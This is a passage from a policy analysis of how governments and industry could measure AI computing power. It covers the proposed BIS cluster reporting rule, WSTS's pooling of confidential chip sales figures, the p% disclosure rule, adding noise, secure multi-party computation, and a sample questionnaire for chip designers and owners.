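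Providers would also have needed a way to recognise a large training run. According to Tan, they generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they are technically able to. BIS proposed that providers report a run if they knew of it or were aware that one was highly probable. A provider could often infer a large training run from the customer's bill, since few other jobs occupy 100,000 connected chips for weeks.

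### Objections and support

Industry groups mainly objected to the frequency of the reports proposed in September 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and recommended annual reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also considered quarterly reporting too burdensome in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024).

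This objection is more convincing for safety tests than for clusters. If a company's compute grows as fast as the world's total stock, an annual figure will be far too low by the time the next one is due, while a quarterly figure will be about 21% too low. BIS could have asked for a one-page cluster form every quarter and the longer answers about models once a year.

CCIA also asked for consistent guidance on measuring compute and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. The draft needed the guidance because it did not specify how precise the measurements had to be. The public would have lost little from the exemption, since the Defense Production Act already restricted disclosure. In its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association asked how BIS would protect the stored data and whether BIS could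 manage the amount of information it was requesting.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the thresholds might miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Missing those models is a serious problem for a rule about dangerous models, because developers can make a model more capable without using more compute. It matters much less for a count of clusters, where the aim is to measure computing power.

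Two organisations concerned about the dangers of advanced AI wanted BIS to collect more. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, who could have provided a check on what their companies reported. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) proposed extra reports on significant unexpected developments. It also suggested matching the reporting schedule to the usual length of a training run, because a month-long run that a company had not planned in advance could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

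### After the order's revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the quarterly reporting rule, so BIS no longer had to finish it. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so the government could still send companies another survey about their clusters.

The revocation of Biden's order removed only part of the cloud proposal's basis. The requirement to report training runs came from that order, but the identity checks on providers' direct customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021. A later notice from the Trump administration (2025) lists the 2021 order among the measures against foreign cyberattacks and mentions no revocation other than that of Biden's order. Even so, the identity checks did not take effect, and in May 2026 Tan described cloud access as largely unregulated. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access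 Loop* still calls for rules requiring providers to verify their customers and report them to federal authorities.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make such rules easier to write. BIS has traditionally controlled shipments of goods, but a customer who uses a computer remotely receives no shipment. The bill would extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Gear Live, and the Senate was then considering it. If BIS used the new power, cloud providers would have to check whether their customers needed a licence. Licence applications could show how many chips some foreign customers wanted to rent, but would not cover American customers or foreign customers who did not need a licence.

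Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order therefore does not replace the compulsory reports.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of those models have duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, but neither law requires them to report how much compute they own, rent or use. An official can tell that a covered model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but not how many more.

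### A confidential file or a national statistic

The quarterly rule would probably have given BIS useful confidential data on a few companies, but not a national statistic. BIS did not propose to publish a total. It might have found a way to do so, since it uses its industry surveys to benchmark whole sectors, but a total for so few companies could reveal a lot about the largest of them.

Such a total would also have been incomplete, because a company could own 20 separate clusters, each with 90% of the threshold speed, and report none of them. Together they would have the compute of 1.8 million H100s at 16 bits, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The original threshold corresponds to 140 megawatts of H100s, whereas European energy reporting starts at 500 kilowatts.

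Adding up the reports would have been difficult as well. Suppose a company planned to open a cluster on 1 September. The cluster would appear as a plan in the April and July reports, then as a new cluster in October, so BIS would need an identifier for each cluster to avoid counting it three times. The draft regulation covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster, whereas the order had covered merely possessing one. An owner that had finished building before the rule began might have argued it had nothing to report.

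The total would not have matched the compute located in the United States either. The rule covered American companies' foreign branches but apparently not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Whether an American company had to report a data centre in Norway might therefore have depended on whether it owned the site through a branch or a Norwegian subsidiary.

BIS planned to check companies' answers for completeness but did not describe any routine check of their accuracy. The Defense Production Act would have allowed inspections, and officials could have compared a company's answers with its electricity use and Nvidia's sales records. Even a short confidential list of clusters, with the type and number of chips in each, would have let the government test the satellite-based estimates that outside researchers publish. BIS could then have published the average error without revealing any company's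 figures.

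## Pooling the confidential figures of rival companies

Rival chip makers have pooled their confidential sales figures since 1986 without showing them to one another. Each company sends its figures to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip makers, and gets back totals for the whole market. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) gives one of these totals publicly. Cloud providers and AI chip designers could set up a similar pool for AI compute. That would be harder because most AI chip designers have stayed out of WSTS, and because a few companies hold so much of the world's AI compute that a total can reveal one company's figure.

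### What chip makers report and get back

According to WSTS's *Semiconductor market insights* (2024), members must report their sales every month, by value and number of units, for each product category. They also report sales for use in cars every quarter and sales by end use, such as computers or industry, once a year. Reporting figures by country is voluntary. The unit counts are especially valuable because outsiders have to estimate Nvidia's unit sales from its revenue and a guessed price.

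WSTS set this timetable for the figures for October 2026:

1. Members enter their sales in an online form by 13 November.
2. An outside firm in each region, the data collection agent, checks the figures and asks the company about anything that looks wrong.
3. The regional agents send their totals to a worldwide agent by 20 November.
4. The worldwide agent adds estimates for companies that do not take part.
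5. Members can read the finished report on 1 December.

Two of the three agents are accounting firms. One of them, Moss Adams in California, covers the Americas and Asia and is also the worldwide agent, according to WSTS's *Partners*. WSTS itself never receives an individual company's figures, according to its *Information Management*, so its staff cannot leak them.

The agents check whether the figures are complete, consistent and plausible. This should catch a company that enters dollars in the column for units. WSTS does not describe any audits, so a member that always reported 5% too little might go undetected. It would gain little, though, because members use the totals themselves.

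Companies join mainly to get the totals. A member that submits its data on time receives the consolidated report, according to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. Suppose a company's chip sales in one category rise from $2 billion to $2.2 billion in a year, while total sales in that category rise from $10 billion to $12 billion. The company's own accounts show 10% growth, but it needs the pooled total to see that its market share has fallen from 20% to about 18%. WSTS's *Membership* lists annual fees of $450 to $26,000, depending on revenue, which is very little for a large chip maker.

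Members get much more detailed figures than the public. Their monthly report covers 146 product categories by revenue and 188 by units, according to WSTS. Other organisations can buy a subscription through trade associations. Anyone can download WSTS's historical sales figures, but the public releases use very broad product categories. For example, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) includes AI chips in the $299.5 billion of "logic" sales for 2025 but doesn't list them separately. An older edition of the category list, WSTS (2017), has a heading for logic chips in "computer & peripherals" but none for AI chips.

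### The AI chip companies outside the pool

WSTS's *Member Companies* listed almost 50 firms in March 2026. The table shows which of the nine largest chip companies were among them and gives each company's share of world chip revenue in 2025, as reported by the research firm Gartner (2026).

| Company | Share of revenue | WSTS member |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 15.8% | No |
| Samsung | 9.1% | Yes |
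| SK Hynix | 7.6% | Yes |
| Intel | 6.0% | No |
| Micron | 5.2% | Yes |
| Qualcomm | 4.7% | No |
| Broadcom | 4.3% | No |
| AMD | 4.1% | No |
| Apple | 3.1% | No |

The six non-members in the table earned 38% of the world's chip revenue. Huawei, Cambricon, Google and Amazon are not members either. Google and Amazon would have few sales to report, since they mostly use their AI chips themselves.

In *The Definitive Dataset for Global Semiconductor Shipments*, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, advertises that all of the WSTS data comes directly from member companies, but WSTS itself says it adds estimates. The 2026 timetable marks the days on which Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Qualcomm announce their results as "NPE" days, which apparently stands for non-participant estimates. WSTS therefore seems to estimate AI chip sales from the same quarterly accounts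 that Epoch AI uses, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

These estimates also depend on what counts as a chip sale. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026, which nearly matches calendar 2025, was $215.9 billion, but Gartner credits it with only $125.7 billion. Gartner probably leaves out much of what Nvidia earns from servers and network equipment. WSTS must have made a similar deduction, because if its logic category included all of Nvidia's revenue, adding Gartner's figures for Qualcomm and Broadcom would leave only $12 billion for all other makers of logic chips combined.

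WSTS has much better evidence on memory, because all three major makers of high-bandwidth memory are members. Every leading AI chip needs this memory, so a count of the units sold would be a good check on estimates of chip production. Revenue would be a poor check, because it also rises with prices. In June 2026, WSTS forecast that memory sales would rise 3.5-fold in a year, to $804 billion. Factories cannot expand that quickly, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. By December, WSTS had raised its forecast for all chips in 2026 from $1.51 trillion to $1.80 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

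### When a large member leaves

Intel and AMD, which made about 90% of the world's microprocessors, used to belong to WSTS. AMD left in late 2011, and Intel confirmed in February 2012 that it had left too, as EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS* reported. While both took part, Intel could subtract its own sales from the total to get a good estimate of AMD's. Without AMD, Intel could learn little from the reported figures. Some analysts thought this was why Intel left, although Intel said only that WSTS was "no longer a fit". Cost is unlikely to have been the reason, since AMD's annual fee would have been $1,700.

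After Intel left, one analyst said that WSTS's microprocessor figures would be "pure guessing", and another feared for the organisation's survival. WSTS survived because most of its categories had enough other members. Semico Research's *Intel Leaves WSTS* pointed out that Qualcomm, Broadcom and Apple did not report either. Semico had a reason to play down the value of WSTS's pooled figures because it sells its own forecasts, but it was right that WSTS could carry on without them.

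A similar scheme for factory capacity did collapse. The Semiconductor Industry Association published quarterly figures on chip factories' capacity and how much of it they used. TSMC withdrew in 2011 because it considered detailed capacity figures trade secrets. Its Taiwanese rival UMC followed, explaining that if it had stayed, the results would have reflected "a data pool of one". According to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), the scheme had covered 88% of world capacity in the 1990s and 70% before the Taiwanese companies left, but only 57% afterwards. The association then ended the scheme. Nearly three years later, *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (Jewell, 2014) reported that there had been no reliable global capacity data since.

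Nvidia would have little reason to join a pool for AI chips, just as Intel had little reason to stay in one for microprocessors. It already knows most of the total, because it sells most of the chips. The large cloud providers are closer to one another in size, so each could learn more about its position in the market from a total. A voluntary pool is therefore more likely to work among cloud providers than among chip designers.

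### The p% rule

Statistical offices also collect figures from rival companies, and they have rules for deciding which totals are safe to publish. A common one is the p% rule. The office subtracts the two largest companies' figures from the total and withholds the total if

remainder < p% of the largest company's figure.

The rule protects the largest company's figure from the second-largest company, which can estimate it most closely. If three companies have 55,000, 30,000 and 15,000 chips and the office publishes the total of 100,000, the second largest can subtract its own chips and learn that the other two have 70,000 between them. The largest therefore has at most 70,000, which is 27% above its true figure. If the companies have 60,000, 32,000 and 8,000 chips, the same subtraction gives 68,000, which is only 13% too high. If the office sets p at 20, it may publish the total in the first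 case but not in the second.

The next table applies the rule, with p set to 20, to these two cases and to a hypothetical market for AI chips sold to outside buyers.

| Case | Largest | Second | Remainder | 20% of largest | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 55 | 30 | 15 | 11 | Yes |
| Three companies, more concentrated | 60 | 32 | 8 | 12 | No |
| AI chip sales, if Nvidia had 85%, Broadcom 10% and AMD 5% | 85 | 10 | 5 | 17 | No |

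A count by owner would be much safer than a count by designer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the office subtracts the two largest owners' shares, at least 29% of the total remains. The largest owner has at most 71%, and a fifth of that is 14.2%, so the world total would pass the test however the five companies divide their share.

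The office often couldn't publish totals for individual countries, because a small country may have only one or two large AI data centres. It may then have to withhold other figures as well. If it published a combined total of 130,000 chips for Sweden, Norway and Finland, along with 60,000 for Sweden and 40,000 for Norway, readers could work out that Finland had 30,000. To protect Finland's figure, it would also have to withhold the Swedish figure, the Norwegian figure or the combined total.

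A total for cloud providers can also reveal how much a dominant customer, such as Microsoft at CoreWeave, rents. The office should therefore apply the test twice, once to the providers' shares and once to the customers'.

### What the alternatives cost

The simplest way to protect a company's data is to withhold any total that would reveal it. The US Geological Survey does this in its mineral statistics, marking withheld figures with a "W". Tables of AI compute by country could have many withheld figures, so an office would need other methods.

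The office could publish broader categories, combining AI chips with other processors until no company dominates the total. WSTS's public logic category is an example of such a category, but it is of little use for measuring AI compute. Combining countries keeps the figures more useful, because a total for the Nordic countries can still cover AI chips alone.

Delaying publication makes a figure less sensitive, but also less useful in a fast-growing market. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a six-month-old total is 62% of the current one and a year-old total is 38%. A reader who knows the growth rate can correct for this, but not for a sudden change in that rate. A total that fails the p% rule still fails it after a delay, although disclosing it then is less harmful.

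The office could publish a range instead of an exact figure, such as between 1 and 2 million chips for a country. This may be enough to compare that country with one that has 50,000. But the published range would not change if the true number rose by 73%, from 1.1 to 1.9 million.

The office could ask the company at risk for permission to publish the total. If the companies' figures are 60, 32 and 8, only the largest company would need to consent. It could subtract its own figure from the total and find that the other two had 40 together, but this is 25% more than the second company's 32, so the second company would still be adequately protected. However, the largest company can withdraw its consent in a year when the figures are embarrassing.

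The office could add noise by multiplying each company's figure by a secret random factor before summing them. The US Census Bureau has done this for its local business statistics, *County Business Patterns*, since the 2007 edition. The method works best when there are many companies, because their random errors largely cancel out. They don't cancel out when one company is much larger than the rest. For example, if a company with 60% of the chips gets a factor of 1.2, that alone makes the total 12% too high.

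Even so, adding noise seems the best option for AI compute, because the total more than doubles each year and a 12% error would not hide that growth, as it would for a statistic that normally changes by 2% a year. If the total rose from 10 million to 26 million, and each published total could be up to 12% too high or too low, the published growth would be between 2.0-fold and 3.3-fold. The office can reduce this error by keeping each company's noise factor the same from year to year. If all the companies grow at the same rate, the published growth rate will then be exactly right.

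### Adding up figures that nobody sees

WSTS's members have to trust the agents with their figures. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for that trust. It is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their figures without revealing them to each other.

Suppose cloud providers A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 thousand chips. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so that 1,050 becomes 50. Each provider splits its figure into three parts, choosing two at random and the third so that all three add up to its figure. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other providers.

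| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 50 | 417 | 871 | 762 |
| B's figure, 30 | 188 | 905 | 937 |
| C's figure, 20 | 664 | 210 | 146 |
| Sum, last three digits | 269 | 986 | 845 |

A's three parts add up to 2,050, which becomes 50 when only the last three digits are kept. B sees only one of those parts, 871, which could belong to any figure from 0 to 999. Each provider then adds up the parts in its column and announces the result. The three results add up to 2,100, and the last three digits give the correct total of 100.

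Boston has used a version of this method to study the gap between men's and women's pay. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, wanted pay data that many companies would not hand over to anyone. Computer scientists at Boston University wrote software that added a random number to each of an employer's figures. The university's server added up the disguised figures. The council, which alone could decrypt the random numbers, added those up, and the difference between the two sums was the true total. Neither organisation could uncover an employer's pay data without the other's help. In 2016 about 70 employers, with more than 110,000 staff in total, took part.

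The method keeps each company's input secret, but companies can still infer information about their rivals from the result. In the example above, A can work out from the total that B and C have 50 between them, and if B and C share their figures with each other, they can work out A's exactly. The organisers would still have to apply the p% rule or a similar one.

The method also cannot detect a false input. If A enters 80 instead of 50, the total is 130 and looks normal. Software can reject impossible entries, such as a negative number of chips, but not a plausible lie or mistake. WSTS's agents can telephone a company whose sales have tripled in a month, but such a call is much harder to make when the system hides every figure from everyone.

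Cryptography is probably not worth the trade-off for AI compute. Chip makers have trusted accounting firms with their sales figures for decades, and neither Intel nor AMD blamed a leak when it left, so cryptography would not have given them a reason to stay. It could be more useful where no agent is acceptable to everyone, for example if American and Chinese companies wanted a joint total.

### What official statisticians ask now

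Unlike WSTS, a statistical office can require Nvidia to answer. US law makes the Census Bureau's main business surveys compulsory and allows the bureau to use the answers only for statistics. This restriction gives companies a reason to answer honestly, since they need not fear that an export control official or a tax inspector will read the form. It also prevents those officials from using data they may need.

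National statistical offices have so far asked little about AI hardware. In a supplement to its business survey, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had bought computing power or specialised equipment to use AI, but not how much. EIA's energy pilots covered servers, but the questions for its national survey are not yet public.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international manual for calculating GDP and related figures, recommends that countries show investment in AI separately within software. Many countries plan to adopt it around 2030. But AI chips will remain part of a wider category of computer and communications equipment, along with laptops and telephones.

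National accounts have a consistent rule for assigning equipment to countries. In the earlier example, a French firm rents 10,000 chips that an American company has in Norway. A long-term operation in Norway counts as a Norwegian business even if its owner is American, so the chips count as Norwegian investment. The rent is a Norwegian export of services and a French import. If every country followed this rule, each chip would count as investment only once. But the accounts record money, not computing power, and the same amount of money buys more computing power when spent on Blackwell chips than on H100s.

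### Voluntary or compulsory

A voluntary scheme is quicker to start, needs no new law and can cross borders. It also makes companies more willing to explain which questions they cannot answer. But companies can decline to take part. The largest stay out of WSTS, and most companies ignored the Texas survey of data centres' water use. Those that do take part may choose what to show.

Compulsory reporting ensures participation but not accuracy, and it takes longer. The cryptocurrency miners' lawsuit stopped one American survey within a month because the agency had skipped the public comments. A national law also covers only some companies, though this matters less for AI compute than for most industries because most of the large owners and chip designers are American. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis already requires American companies to report on the businesses they own abroad. A survey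 on the same model could include foreign subsidiaries, which the proposed cluster rule apparently left out, but it would still miss Chinese companies.

It is probably best to make the simple counts compulsory and begin the harder questions as a voluntary trial. Every large owner must already know how many chips it has, if only for its accounts and insurance, but far fewer have consistent records of how those chips are used.

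### A sample questionnaire

The following questionnaire would go to every company that designs data-centre AI chips, and to every company that owns or rents at least 1,000 of them.

| Respondent | Items | Unit | Frequency | Checks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Chips delivered, by model, buyer and country of delivery, including chips for their own use | Chips | Quarterly | Sales accounts, memory makers' deliveries | World total, if it passes the p% rule |
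| Chip owners | Chips running and in storage, by model and country | Chips | Quarterly | Designers' deliveries, site visits | Totals by country or region after six months |
| Chip owners | Electricity used by servers with AI chips | Megawatt-hours | Yearly | Meters, electricity bills | National total after six months |
| Cloud providers | Time available and time rented, with the name of each large customer | Chip-hours | Quarterly | Bills, customers' own answers | National totals after six months |
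| Cloud providers (voluntary) | Chips that customers requested at the current price and did not get | Chips | Quarterly | Comparison of customers' names across providers | National total, as a range |
| AI developers (voluntary) | Time spent on training, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers | Chip-hours | Yearly | Providers' bills for the total, but not for the split | Percentages for the whole industry after a year |

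Respondents report the number of chips of each model, which the office can convert to H100-equivalents with one public table. This avoids the confusion over numerical precision that makes China's total hard to interpret. It also lets the office recalculate earlier years if it later prefers a measure that includes memory.

The office counts only owners' answers towards the total supply. When a company rents chips and rents them out again, its answers help the office trace the final user but don't add to the chip count. Customers' names also help the office measure unmet demand. If a developer asks two providers for the same 50,000 chips, the office can see both requests and ask the developer how many it needs.

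Each question should have a "not measured" box, because a company that must enter a number may invent one. For each question, the office should publish the response rate and the number of companies that ticked this box. If a total fails the p% rule, the office can combine countries or add noise, keeping each company's random factor the same from year to year.

The most useful check is to compare what sellers and buyers report. Suppose designers report delivering a million chips to American data centres in a year, while owners report 880,000 new chips in use and 90,000 in storage. That leaves 30,000 chips unaccounted for. Some may still be with a server maker, and others may belong to companies below the threshold. The rest may have gone abroad illegally. Designers name their buyers, so the office would know whom to ask. But the confidentiality rules that made companies willing to answer would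 normally stop it from telling export control officials what it found.
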